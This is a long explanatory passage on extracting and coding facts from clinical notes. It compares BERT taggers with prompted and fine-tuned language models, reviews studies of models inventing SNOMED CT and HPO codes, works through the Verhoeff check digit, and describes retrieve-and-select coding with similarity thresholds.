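Most trained taggers, which learn from annotated notes, now build on BERT, a type of language model that Google introduced in 2018. It labels the words of a text and doesn't write anything itself. Hasheminasab, Jamil and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for clinical note processing*, describe the usual labelling scheme, in which B marks the beginning of an item, I its continuation and O anything outside an item. With their nine labels for drug information, the metformin line would look like this:

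| Word | Label |
|---|---|
| Metformin | B-Drug |
| 500 | B-Strength |
| mg | I-Strength |
| bd | B-Frequency |
| stopped | O |

None of the nine labels records that a patient has stopped a drug, so the most important word in the line gets no label. The system would need one more component to set the context and another to link the strength and frequency to the drug.

Taggers can also lose accuracy when used at a new hospital. Hasheminasab and colleagues trained the BioBERT tagger on American notes to assign nine drug labels, and it scored 0.958 on other American notes. On notes from a hospital network in Pakistan, it scored only 0.766. Training it on local notes instead raised the score to 0.911. The local collection had only 200 notes in total, which a hospital could realistically label by itself.

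For a narrow task, a tagger can match or beat a much larger model. Weng and colleagues tested how well systems recognised negated findings for twelve alert words in radiology reports, such as "fracture" and "infarct". Three taggers trained on 4,200 labelled reports reached F1 scores of 0.982 to 0.985 under their best conditions. GPT-5.3 Chat reached 0.974 with only ten examples in its prompt. Processing the 1,200 test reports cost $21.80 with GPT-5.3 Chat and one cent with ALBERT, one of the taggers. However, the team estimated that labelling the taggers' training reports by hand would take 63 to 126 hours.

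A hospital can reduce that work by having the larger model label the training reports. ALBERT scored 0.972 when trained on GPT-5.3 Chat's labels and 0.977 when trained on human labels for the same kind of random sample. This approach makes sense for a task that a hospital has to repeat millions of times, but prompting the larger model directly is simpler for a few hundred unusual letters.

### Prompted and fine-tuned language models

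A general-purpose language model can do all three extraction tasks in one response. The prompt describes the facts to find and the output format, and may include a few worked examples. Fine-tuning trains the model further on many pairs of notes and correct answers. Either way, the model writes its answer as new text, so it can omit facts or invent new ones.

How well prompting works depends heavily on the task. *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (Han, Yagahara and colleagues, 2026) tested models on published case reports labelled with 113 categories of information, some of which separate the patient's findings from other people's. Two BERT taggers scored 0.836 and 0.841. The best prompted model, MedGemma 27B, scored 0.337 without examples. The eight larger language models scored 0.882 to 0.914 after fine-tuning on the same sentences as the taggers.

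Forcing the prompted models to produce valid JSON barely changed most of their scores, which suggests that they struggled with the categories rather than the format. Han and colleagues tested only open models and no prompts with examples, so 0.337 isn't the upper limit for prompting. But a hospital with its own detailed labelling rules should expect to provide examples.

Their study also shows that a limit on output length can cause a system to lose facts. When the team limited the output to 900 tokens (words or parts of words), the fine-tuned models' scores fell below those of the BERT taggers. The output reached the limit for about a fifth of the sentences, which held about half of all the facts in the test. The larger models found 57–59% of the facts in sentences whose output was cut off, compared with 91–94% in the others. The researchers' software kept the complete items and, where possible,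 closed the broken JSON. In a working system, this repair could make an incomplete answer look complete. A converter should therefore check whether the model reached its output limit and, if so, split the note and try again.

Negation was one of the easier attributes in this test. Med42-70B, one of the fine-tuned models, had an F1 score of 0.95 for negated findings in the patient. It found 92% of the patient's findings overall but only 41% of findings about someone else. A system like this could handle "Denies chest pain" well and still get "Mother breast ca" wrong. In *Beyond Negation Detection*, Kocaman, Gul and colleagues (2025) also found that commercial cloud services were weak on facts about someone else. Their own trained models, part of a competing product, did 10.1% better on these facts.

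Language models can mishandle negation when it is worded unusually. In one case from Singh and colleagues, a patient with dementia says, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there". Eight of eleven small models chose a form of dementia that typically causes visual hallucinations. When the same case said "no hallucinations" in clinical language, eight of eleven chose the correct disease.

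Longer prompts don't always help. *Supervised Fine-Tuning or In-Context Learning?* (Baroian, 2025) tested GPT-4o on patients' forum posts about drug side effects. GPT-4o scored 0.831 with a short prompt, 0.787 with a long one, and 0.871 after fine-tuning on 100 examples.

Model size matters mostly among the smallest models. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) reports average scores of 0.77 for small and medium models and 0.78 for large ones, but only 0.57 for the smallest group. Very small models may also extract too much. In Martin, Lee and colleagues' *A Large Language Model Leaderboard for Clinical Note Entity Extraction* (2026), Llama 3.2 3B found 97% of the conditions that reviewers had recorded from hospital charts in Calgary, but only 40% of its positive answers were correct.

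### Source quotations

Whatever method a hospital uses, each extracted fact should carry a verbatim quotation from the note. For metformin, the extraction step could produce this:

```json
{
  "drug": "Metformin",
  "strength": "500 mg",
  "frequency": "bd",
  "status": "stopped",
  "reasonStopped": "AKI",
  "person": "patient",
  "quote": "Metformin 500 mg bd, stopped 3/5 (AKI)",
  "start": 63,
  "end": 101
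}
```

The last two numbers give the quotation's position in the note, counted in characters. Software can check that the quoted words appear there, which exposes many invented facts, and a reviewer can go straight to the right line. The position matters because the same words may appear twice in a letter, once in an old drug list and once in the current one. If a model has rewritten the note first, the quotation must still come from the original, because otherwise the check only confirms that the record matches the rewrite.

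An accurate quotation may still fail to support the fact. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, asked models clinical questions and had them support their answers with quotations from treatment guidelines. Claude Opus 5 supplied verbatim quotations for 98.0% of its claims but fully supported only 37.1%. Single facts from a note should be easier to support than claims about treatment, but the quotation still has to include the words that set the context. In the example note, quoting "breast ca" without "Mother" would seem to confirm that the woman herself has cancer.

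Very long quotations still leave a reviewer with a lot to read. In *Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs* (2026), a language model's quotations included 85% of the relevant text, but together they covered about a third of each note.

*Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) suggests testing whether a quoted passage is sufficient by giving the model only that passage and asking the same question again. If the answer changes, the passage is not enough. About half of the passages that models chose failed this test. If a note raises a possible embolism and later excludes it, a quotation of just "?PE" would fail because the model would report the embolism as suspected.

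### PIGEON's synthetic letters

The Essen system, PIGEON (Patient Information Generation from Organized Notes), was trained to extract data using synthetic letters. The hospital already had structured FHIR data, so Eryılmaz and colleagues generated the letters from that data and used it as the correct answers.

The team started with the records of 41,175 patients with cancer, which contained 57 million FHIR resources. A program randomly selected facts for each letter. Templates turned some of these facts into drug lists, using six layouts, and laboratory tables, using five. The team had found all of these layouts in real letters. Qwen3-235B, a large open model, wrote the medical history and the account of the hospital stay. The team kept real letters out of the prompts so that the model couldn't reproduce private text.

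This produced 75,000 synthetic letters, each with a JSON file of the facts behind it. The team used 90% of them to fine-tune MedGemma 27B and kept the other 7,500, which were about different patients, for testing. Three dermatologists and a medical student then checked the fine-tuned model's output for 30 real discharge letters from various departments. They also checked the output of Qwen3-235B, which had received only a prompt with one example.

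| Type of fact | PIGEON, synthetic letters (F1) | PIGEON, real letters (correct) | Qwen3-235B, real letters (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medications | Names 0.9997, dosages 0.999, codes 0.94 | 93.0% of 171 | 79.7% of 197 |
| Medications in free text | 0.98 | 89.5% of 19 | 26.8% of 97 |
| Laboratory values | 0.999 | 97.9% of 327 | 96.9% of 323 |
| Tumour information | 0.99 | 86.1% of 79 | 56.5% of 223 |
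| Main diagnoses, ICD category | 0.88 | 78.9% of 237 | 75.8% of 194 |
| Procedures | Descriptions 0.90, codes 0.63 | 61.3% of 137 | 43.5% of 138 |

The scores on synthetic data are for the model's raw output, while the results for real letters include corrections by the code-search module. The 78.9% for main diagnoses covers only the ICD category, such as E11 for type 2 diabetes. The team gives no real-letter result for full codes, which add detail, such as E11.2 for type 2 diabetes with kidney complications.

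Fine-tuning clearly helped. MedGemma is much smaller than Qwen3-235B, but a higher share of its output was correct for every type of fact in the table. The difference was small for laboratory values and main diagnoses but very large for medications in free text. Qwen3 often repeated information, put it in the wrong place or added irrelevant details.

### The drop from synthetic to real letters

Some of the drop comes from stricter scoring. The synthetic test scored each field separately, but on real letters an item counted as correct only if every field was right, so a medication needed the correct name, dosage and code. Multiplying the three synthetic scores gives about 0.94, close to the 93.0% on real letters. The comparison is rough because F1 scores aren't probabilities, but it suggests PIGEON handled real drug lists about as well as synthetic ones.

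The same applies to procedures. Their descriptions scored 0.90 and their codes 0.73 after correction. Multiplied together, these give about 66%, not far above the 61.3% on real letters. Procedures were already difficult in the synthetic test. A single code in the German OPS catalogue can specify the body part, side, technique and surgical route, and a letter may mention these details in different places.

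A diagnosis with a wrong date was also counted as entirely wrong, and the published scores don't show how often this happened. Human judgement also adds some uncertainty. When two dermatologists reviewed the same six letters, they agreed on 87.7% of their 187 shared judgements.

The synthetic letters were probably also easier to read. The training and test letters came from the same generator, which used the same few layouts for drugs and laboratory results. Every correct answer had a source in the letter, because the program had put it there. In real letters, doctors use local shorthand, paste old text and mention diseases they have ruled out. A language model given a list of a patient's diagnoses is unlikely to write "?PE, CTPA neg". A high synthetic score therefore shows mainly that PIGEON can recover facts from letters like those its generator produces.

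### Omissions in the clinician review

The results for real letters measure precision, the percentage of the items each model extracted that were correct. Both models processed the same 30 letters, but the reviewers judged 237 main diagnoses from PIGEON and 194 from Qwen3, so these totals can't be the number of diagnoses in the letters. A medication with a missing dosage counted as wrong, but a medication that the model missed completely didn't lower the score.

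This matters because PIGEON tended to omit information when it was uncertain. Eryılmaz and colleagues present this as a strength, and the omissions do reduce the number of invented facts. They also raise precision, while any loss of recall stays hidden.

Converting the percentages back into counts shows how much could be missing. PIGEON extracted about 159 correct medication items and Qwen3 about 157, but for tumour information PIGEON had 68 correct items and Qwen3 had 126. The published figures don't show whether PIGEON missed dozens of facts about tumours or Qwen3 listed the same facts several times. The same doubt applies to drugs in free text, where Qwen3 had 26 correct items and PIGEON had 17. Earlier tests of the *Infherno* converter found that language models often skip drugs outside the main medication list.

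To count omissions, reviewers have to list the facts in each letter before they see the model's output. That is slow, but a hospital only needs to do it for a test sample. In everyday use, the software can use source quotations to shade every passage that supports an extracted fact, so the reviewer only has to look for important information in the unshaded text. If the converter had missed the woman's reaction to penicillin, the line "Penicillin: rash" would be unshaded.

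## Why language models misremember codes

After extraction, "T2DM" still needs a code. The simplest approach is to ask the language model for one, but a model can get the code wrong even for a term it can explain. For example, it can describe what a tremor is and how doctors treat it but fail to produce HP:0001337, the identifier for tremor in the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO).

Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025), in *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers*, asked two models from 2024 for the identifiers of 18,988 HPO terms. GPT-4o got 8.8% right and Llama 3.1 405B got 9.3%.

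### Arbitrary, rare and written in pieces

The Human Phenotype Ontology code for tremor is HP:0001337, and nothing about those digits suggests shaking. The designers of medical code systems often choose meaningless numbers on purpose. SNOMED International's *SCTID Representation* says that nobody can infer anything about a concept's meaning from its number. A model can often work out an unfamiliar medical word from its Greek or Latin parts, but to know an arbitrary number it has to have seen that number next to the term, probably many times.

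A partly wrong code is less of a problem in ICD-10 than in SNOMED CT. Every ICD-10 code for type 2 diabetes starts with E11, so a model that gets the start right and the end wrong still stays within the right disease. A wrong SNOMED CT code that happens to exist could stand for any concept, related or not.

Identifiers are also rare in the text that models learn from. Doctors and researchers often write "tremor" but seldom add the HPO number. Hier and colleagues searched PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, and found an average of 30,903 hits for an HPO term but only 1.1 for its identifier. How often the identifier appeared in papers and how often curators had used the term to annotate a disease predicted the models' success much better than the term's length or place in the hierarchy. Curators had never used about 40% of the terms, and the models got only 0.3% of those right.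 *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?* (2024) had already found, in tests that included ICD-10, that accuracy was similarly linked to how often a term and its identifier appear together on the web.

Finally, a model writes an identifier in pieces. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) explain in *Reframing ontology fact acquisition during large language model fine-tuning* that Llama 3.1 8B splits a seven-digit code into segments such as 123-456-7. It would therefore write the number for tremor as 000, 133 and 7, choosing each piece as a likely continuation of the text so far. Nothing in this process checks that the finished number exists or belongs to the right term. For example, HP:0001251 means ataxia, a loss of coordination, and HP:0001250 means seizure. If the model got only the last piece wrong, it could record seizures for a patient with ataxia, and the code would still look normal.

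### Training a model on the codes

An obvious remedy is to teach the model the codes. Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi tried this in *From memorization to generalization*, published in April 2026. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, on HPO, the Gene Ontology (which describes what genes and their products do) and the official list of human genes.

The gene list allows an unusually direct comparison because every gene has both a meaningful code and an arbitrary one. The gene for tumor protein p53, for instance, has the symbol TP53 and the number HGNC:11998. If a model can learn the symbols but not the numbers, the difference must come from the kind of code, because the genes are the same.

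For each of the three lists, the team chose 600 terms for training and withheld another 600. Both sets ranged from common to rare terms. The team wrote five versions of each question and trained the model on them for 20 rounds.

| Task | Trained terms: right before | Trained terms: right after | Withheld terms: newly right | Withheld terms: newly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPO term to identifier | 0.5% | 21.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
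| Gene Ontology term to identifier | 1.0% | 43.7% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Gene name to number | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gene name to symbol | 79.5% | 98.8% | 8.2% | 4.3% |

The model memorised some of the arbitrary identifiers it was trained on, but this barely helped it with identifiers withheld from training. It got slightly fewer of the withheld Gene Ontology identifiers right after training than before. For gene symbols, its accuracy on withheld terms rose modestly, from 83.5% to 87.4%. This gain makes sense because a symbol often abbreviates the gene's name, and a model can learn how such abbreviations work.

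The model's internal representations support the same explanation. Language models represent each piece of text as a long list of numbers, and texts with related meanings tend to have similar lists. Pericharla and colleagues found that gene names were more similar to their own symbols than to other genes' symbols, but they found no such match between terms and arbitrary identifiers. They caution that the effect for symbols was modest and explains only part of the result.

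The study also tested the reverse task of naming the term for a given identifier. Without extra training, GPT-4o named the correct term for 0% of HPO identifiers, compared with 8.8% accuracy when giving the identifier for a term. Asking a model which term its own code stands for is therefore a poor way to check the code.

More training can teach a model more codes. In their June 2026 follow-up with the same small model, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi taught it 71.9% of 800 HPO identifiers. It learned fastest when, before this training, it had already produced the right answer at least once in 50 random attempts, which suggests that training mostly strengthens existing associations. But it learned only 22 of the 378 withheld Gene Ontology identifiers that it had initially got wrong, and it lost, at least temporarily, 24 of the 44 that it had initially known.

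The international edition of SNOMED CT has about 600 times as many concepts as each training set in the April study, and it changes every month. Neither study tested SNOMED CT, and a larger model could presumably memorise more. But if learning doesn't carry over to other codes, a hospital would have to train the model on every code it might need and then check that it hadn't forgotten the old ones. Pericharla and colleagues don't recommend this, and say looking codes up is more reliable.

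### The parts of a SNOMED CT identifier

Although a SNOMED CT number reveals nothing about the concept's meaning, it does have a structure that software can check. The code for a heart attack, 22298006, has three parts:

| Part | Digits | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Item | 22298 | Distinguishes this concept from others |
| Partition | 00 | Marks it as a concept from the international edition |
| Check digit | 6 | Helps to detect mistakes in the other digits |

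SNOMED International's *Partition Identifier* lists the other partition values, including 01 for a description (a term attached to a concept) and 02 for a relationship between concepts. If the first digit is 1, the code comes from an extension, which is additional content that a country or organisation maintains.

Extension codes are longer because they also contain a seven-digit namespace, which identifies the organisation that issued them. The National Library of Medicine lists the code 442311000124105 in its notes on the US edition. In this code, the item is 44231, the namespace is 1000124, the partition is 10 and the check digit is 5.

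### Working the check digit

The check uses a method that the Dutch mathematician Jacobus Verhoeff published in 1969. SNOMED International's *Check digit computation* presents the method as lookup tables, but two rules produce the same results. Software reads the number from right to left, counting positions from 0, and keeps a running value that begins at 0.

The first rule replaces each digit according to its position. The basic replacements are:

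| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becomes | 1 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 4 |

The software leaves the digit at position 0 unchanged, replaces the digit at position 1 once, replaces the digit at position 2 twice, and so on. The cycle starts again at position 8.

The second rule combines the running value *a* with the replaced digit *b*. It adds *b* to *a* if *a* is below 5, and otherwise subtracts *b* from *a*. It then divides the result by 5 and keeps the remainder, which is always from 0 to 4, so −1 gives 4. Finally, it adds 5 if exactly one of *a* and *b* is 5 or more. The number passes if the final running value is 0.

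The rightmost digit of 22298006 is 6. It stays 6, and combining it with 0 gives 6. The next digit, 0, becomes 1, and combining 6 with 1 gives 5. The next 0 becomes 1 and then 5, and combining 5 with 5 gives 0. The table shows the full calculation for this code and for 22398006, whose third digit from the left is 3 instead of 2.

| Position | Digit in 22298006 | Replaced by | Running value | Digit in 22398006 | Replaced by | Running value |
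|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 8 | 5 | **3** | 6 | 8 |
| 6 | 2 | 9 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 4 |
| 7 | 2 | 4 | **0** | 2 | 4 | **3** |

The original number ends at 0 and passes. The altered one ends at 3 and fails.

The check catches every single-digit error and every swap of two neighbouring digits. It also catches over 94% of several rarer kinds of mistake, such as swapping two digits on either side of a third. Its main weakness is added or missing digits, and SNOMED International expects any check digit to miss about a tenth of those.

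These figures describe people who miscopy a correct code, but a language model may not start from a correct code. For any preceding digits, exactly one of the ten possible final digits is valid, so a number made up at random has a one in ten chance of passing the check. For example, 22398008 passes, although it differs from the code for a heart attack in only two digits.

### Errors that need a lookup

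A terminology server can say whether 22398008 exists and what it means, but the check digit can't. Different kinds of error need different checks:

| Error | What detects it |
|---|---|
| 22398006, with one digit changed | Check digit |
| 787-2, a LOINC code in a SNOMED CT field | Format, because of the hyphen |
| 1572871000006117, a description in a field for concepts | Partition |
| A well-formed number that nobody has issued | Terminology server |
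| A concept that SNOMED CT no longer uses | Terminology server |
| A code from another country's edition | Namespace, or a terminology server with the right edition |
| A real code for something the note doesn't say | Comparison with the note |

The description in the third row is a real number that Kavanagh (2019) came across and raised in *SNOMED Extensions*, a thread on the FHIR community's chat. A search for concepts doesn't find it. Another member recognised it as a description from its second-last digit and traced its namespace to EMIS, a medical software company. Its check digit is correct, so the Verhoeff check alone would have accepted it.

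Inactive codes pass too. SNOMED CT marks a concept as inactive when it turns out to be ambiguous or its meaning changes. According to HL7, SNOMED CT keeps inactive concepts and never reuses their numbers. Old records therefore remain readable, but new records shouldn't use the inactive codes.

A lookup also has to specify the SNOMED CT edition. According to HL7, no single distribution contains every SNOMED CT code, because each country adds its own content to the international edition. A server that holds only the US edition may report a genuine British code as unknown. The release date matters too, since a code that was active last year may be inactive now.

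### Invented codes in GPT-5.2 and Claude

*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) measured how often three more recent models invent SNOMED CT codes. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all of which now have successors. The study used 272 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, 68 of them as the test set, and counted a code as invented if it was not in the March 2025 US edition of SNOMED CT.

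Each model worked in four settings:

- **Phrases given:** the model received the note and the exact position of each phrase to code, 50 phrases at a time.
- **End to end:** it had to find the phrases, count their character positions and code them.
- **Mentions:** it had to find and code the phrases, but could identify each one as, say, the third "hypertension" in the note.
- **Retrieval:** it found the phrases and then chose from codes that a search had returned, which almost eliminated invented codes.

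The table below shows results for the three settings in which the models had to recall the codes themselves. The first figure in each cell is the share of all codes that were invented, and the second is the share of distinct codes that were invented.

| Setting | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases given | 14.3% / 38.2% | 13.6% / 34.5% | 19.3% / 52.5% |
| End to end | 12.2% / 19.5% | 13.6% / 42.2% | 18.8% / 55.0% |
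| Mentions | 13.6% / 28.3% | 10.9% / 24.9% | 17.8% / 34.5% |

The two figures differ because models repeat real codes more than invented ones. Suppose a model writes 100 codes, of which 85 are real and 15 are invented. Common conditions recur, so the 85 real codes include only 20 distinct codes, while the 15 invented codes are all different. Invented codes then make up 15% of all the codes but 43% of the distinct codes (15 of 35).

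The share of all codes that are wrong shows how many entries in a hospital's records would be wrong. The share of distinct codes that are wrong better shows how a model performs outside the few codes it uses constantly. A few invented codes appeared often, but most appeared only once or a few times, so a list of known bad codes would be of limited use.

The paper's text doesn't always match its tables. It gives 52.5% as the highest share of distinct codes that were invented, but the results table shows 55.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 working end to end. More importantly, its conclusion says that about a third of the erroneous codes broke SNOMED CT's format rules, while the tables imply that 96–99% of the distinct invented codes did, nearly always because of a wrong check digit. The "third" may be the share of all distinct codes, including real ones, that broke the rules, which averages about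 36% across these nine results.

This discrepancy matters because, if the tables are right, a few lines of code could have caught nearly all the invented codes without a terminology server. That is more than the 90% expected for random numbers, possibly because many of the made-up numbers that passed the check belonged to real but unrelated concepts. The study would have counted those as mismatches, which are harder to catch, rather than as inventions.

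The abstract also says that giving a model the correct phrases makes it invent more codes. This is true in comparison with the mentions setting, but the end-to-end results are mixed. The prompts may explain part of the pattern. When given the phrases, the model had to supply a code for every one. In the mentions setting, it could leave out a phrase it couldn't code, and the end-to-end prompt told it to enter a row of zeros when unsure.

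### Blood tests, old codes and foreign editions

The phrases that most often led to invented codes were mainly abbreviations from blood tests. MCV, MCH, MCHC and RDW, which describe the size of red blood cells and the haemoglobin in them, recurred in all three models' lists. Born and colleagues found that at least half of the 100 phrases with the most invented codes in each setting without retrieval also appeared in the reference annotations with a valid code, so they could be coded.

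When the Claude models got a code wrong, they tended to give a number that looked like a SNOMED CT code, or a real code that was out of date, whereas GPT-5.2 was more likely to give a code from another system. For MCV, GPT-5.2 sometimes gave 787-2, a correct LOINC code for that test, so it had evidently interpreted the abbreviation correctly. At other times it gave 33728-7, the LOINC code for the largest dimension of a tumour.

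Born and colleagues found almost no link between how common a concept is in discharge summaries and how often the models invented its code. This is compatible with the finding that exposure predicts success, because Hier and colleagues counted how often the identifier itself appears in print. MCV, for example, is very common in hospital notes, but people rarely write its SNOMED CT code beside it.

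Without retrieval, another 3.6–4.7% of distinct codes were real but inactive, which the study counted separately from invented codes. The models' training text contains codes from many releases, often without the release identified, so old and new codes look equally valid.

All three models also mixed codes from different extensions. Depending on the setting, GPT-5.2 used five to eight extensions, Claude Opus 4.6 two to seven, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 five to ten. Even the two that Opus used when it had the phrases came from Britain's National Health Service and Kaiser Permanente, an American healthcare company. About a dozen of the namespaces the models used didn't exist.

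A genuine British code that isn't in the US edition counts as invented under the study's definition. This can't have inflated the results much, because at most 1.3% of distinct codes had a valid format but were missing from the US edition.

### How far to trust these results

Born and colleagues work for Emtelligent, which sells a competing system, and they used that system's output to re-annotate the test set. They did this because the original human annotations sometimes covered a phrase in one note but not in another, and left out parts of SNOMED CT. Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed the new annotations and removed 13% of them. The team then restored the original annotations that didn't overlap with the new ones.

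The researchers acknowledge that this favours their own product, so its accuracy of 87.8% with the phrases given is not a fair comparison. It also makes the language models' accuracy hard to interpret. With the phrases given, their codes fell into three groups:

| Model | Matched the reference | Real but different | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 29.8% | 55.9% | 14.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.3% | 41.1% | 13.6% |
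| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.8% | 41.9% | 19.3% |

Real codes that didn't match the annotation were far more common than invented ones, and check digits can't detect them. Some may have been acceptable, though. In one blood test result, the original annotation for "Creat" was creatinine measurement and the new one is creatinine measurement in serum, so a model that gave the original code would now be marked wrong.

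The invented-code rates are more trustworthy because checking whether a code exists in SNOMED CT doesn't require annotations. However, the rates still vary with the phrases the models had to code. The re-annotated notes contain long lists of blood tests, so notes with fewer laboratory results might produce lower rates. The team also prompted the models to reason only briefly, after finding that longer reasoning lowered accuracy on a small validation set.

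Models can also struggle with codes that have a more meaningful structure. In *Employing General-Purpose and Biomedical Large Language Models with Advanced Prompt Engineering*, Zhang, Heckmann and colleagues (2026) asked four older models, including GPT-4o, for codes needed in studies of drug use and safety, such as ICD-10 and drug classification codes. All four showed limited proficiency.

For SNOMED CT, it is safer not to use codes from a model's memory at all. *Synthetic Hospital* (2026), a collection of artificial patient records, discards every SNOMED CT identifier that its language model proposes. It keeps the name of the diagnosis or finding and uses that to look up the code.

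## Finding a code by search and selection

Software can search a code system for entries that resemble the doctor's phrase, and a language model or a person can then choose one of them. With this method, called retrieve-and-select, the model doesn't have to generate codes from memory, because every candidate comes from the official list. The model can still choose the wrong code, and it can't choose one that the search missed.

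### Searching by words and by meaning

The software first normalises the phrase by expanding abbreviations and removing details that don't belong in the code, such as a dose or a test result. It then searches for the phrase among the names and synonyms in the code system.

Word matching works very well when the doctor and the code system use the same words. *OntologyAligner* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a retrieve-and-select system on 13,390 phrases that belong to terms in the Human Phenotype Ontology. The system chose the right term for 99.9% of phrases that had the same words as one of the term's names, but for only 58.1% of phrases that shared no words with any of them.

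Finding codes for misspelled terms requires approximate matching. One common measure doubles the number of matching letters and divides it by the total number of letters in both words. "Hypertension" and "hypotension" share "hyp" and "tension", so they score 20/23, or 0.87, although one means high blood pressure and the other means low. A spelling match therefore needs a strict threshold.

Searching by meaning uses embeddings, lists of numbers that tend to be similar for texts with similar meanings. The software calculates an embedding for every name in the code system in advance. It then calculates one for the doctor's phrase and finds the names whose embeddings are closest, usually by cosine similarity:

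cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top part multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The bottom part multiplies their lengths, where the length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top is 12 + 12 = 24 and the bottom is 5 × 5 = 25, so the similarity is 0.96, just below the maximum of 1. For (3, 4) and (−4, 3), it is 0. Real embeddings are much longer. Born and colleagues, for example, used 512 numbers per name.

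Accuracy depends partly on the embedding model. Song and colleagues' system reached 87.1–87.7% accuracy with three newer embedding models and 81.6–82.4% with three older ones from the BERT family. A similarity of 0.87 does not mean that a code has an 87% chance of being right. For example, "hypothyroidism" and "hyperthyroidism" occur in similar texts, so a model may give them similar embeddings even though they are opposite conditions.

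### Coding "breast ca"

In the example note, extraction takes the phrase "breast ca" from "Mother breast ca" and records that it concerns the patient's mother. The code will go in the `condition.code` field of a FamilyMemberHistory.

Normalisation affects which code the search returns. SNOMED CT lists "breast cancer" as a synonym of "Malignant neoplasm of breast", but has a separate, narrower concept called "Carcinoma of breast". An exact match therefore returns the broader concept if the software expands "ca" to "cancer", and the narrower one if it expands it to "carcinoma". The software could instead leave the abbreviation alone and search by embedding. The similarity scores below are invented for illustration.

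| Candidate | Type | Similarity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carcinoma of breast | Disorder | 0.88 | Goes to the language model |
| Malignant neoplasm of breast | Disorder | 0.87 | Goes to the language model |
| Family history of malignant neoplasm of breast | Situation | 0.84 | Wrong type |
| Screening for malignant neoplasm of breast | Procedure | 0.75 | Wrong type |
| Carcinoma in situ of breast | Disorder | 0.74 | Goes to the language model |
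| Benign neoplasm of breast | Disorder | 0.66 | Below the threshold |

The filter keeps only disorders, so it excludes the family history concept. The field needs only the disease because the resource already records that the mother had it. A terminology server can apply this kind of filter during the search if the hospital has defined a value set for the field.

Suppose the hospital accepts a candidate automatically if it scores at least 0.95 and leads the next one by at least 0.05, and discards anything below 0.70. No candidate qualifies for automatic acceptance, so the software sends the remaining three and the original line to a language model. Nothing in the note suggests carcinoma in situ, an early form that hasn't invaded the surrounding tissue. Doctors often write "ca" for any cancer, so the best choice is "Malignant neoplasm of breast" (254837009), which is correct whether the writer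 meant cancer or carcinoma.

The software then checks that the model returned a code from the list, and stores the code with the doctor's own words. If the model rejects all the candidates, the software can leave the fact uncoded or refer it to a person.

### Setting the thresholds

*Synthetic Hospital*, the collection of artificial records, shows how a full set of rules can work. After discarding the model's SNOMED CT codes, its software makes up to four attempts to map each name:

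1. It looks for an exact match with a SNOMED CT name or synonym.
2. For diagnoses, it follows the official map between SNOMED CT and ICD-10-CM.
3. It accepts a similar spelling if the score is at least 0.95 for a diagnosis or 0.90 for a finding.
4. It accepts the nearest concept by embedding if the cosine similarity is at least 0.70 for a diagnosis or 0.65 for a finding.

These steps gave a code to 88.0% of the 9,623 diagnoses and 97.5% of the 36,620 findings. Both figures measure coverage, the share of names that received any code, correct or not. Lowering the threshold in the last step would raise coverage, but some of the added codes would be wrong.

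For ICD-10-CM, by contrast, the pipeline keeps the model's suggested code if it exists and is detailed enough for billing. The suggested codes for 83.2% of 53,746 diagnosis mentions passed this test, but it can't detect a real code for the wrong disease. For another 7.3% of mentions, the pipeline kept and flagged a code that had failed every check, and 5.0% had no code. A hospital could make this approach safer by also comparing each suggested code's official name with the diagnosis in the note.

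PIGEON, the Essen hospital's system, requires a similarity of 0.9 before it replaces the model's own code with a search result. This threshold isn't directly comparable with 0.70, because the two systems use different embedding models, in which the same score can mean different things. A hospital has to set its own thresholds, for instance by running the search on a few hundred phrases that people have already coded and counting the wrong codes each threshold would accept.

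### Dictionaries and language models

The best-known comparison of these methods is a competition that SNOMED International held between December 2023 and March 2024. Entrants found phrases in MIMIC-IV discharge notes and linked them to SNOMED CT concepts for findings, procedures and body structures. Davidson, Hardman and colleagues (2025) report the results in *SNOMED CT entity linking challenge*. Each concept's score was the number of characters that both the system and the annotators linked to it, divided by the number that either linked to it. If the annotators marked "CT head" and a system marked only "CT", the system scored 2/7 for that mention. The final score was the average over all concepts, so a rare concept counted as much as a common one.

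| Team | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| KIRI | Dictionary | 0.420 |
| SNOBERT | Two BERT models | 0.419 |
| MITEL-UNIUD | Search, then selection by a fine-tuned language model | 0.378 |

According to Gibboni, in *Meet the winners of the SNOMED CT Entity Linking Challenge*, the winning team had planned to use a language model and built a dictionary only as a baseline, but the dictionary soon looked more promising. Each entry maps a section heading and a phrase to a concept, so the same phrase can have different codes in different parts of a note. The team filled the dictionary from the annotated training notes, SNOMED CT names and extra synonyms, and added variants with the words in a different order. When two matches overlap, KIRI keeps the longer one, and it prefers an entry for the specific section to a general one.

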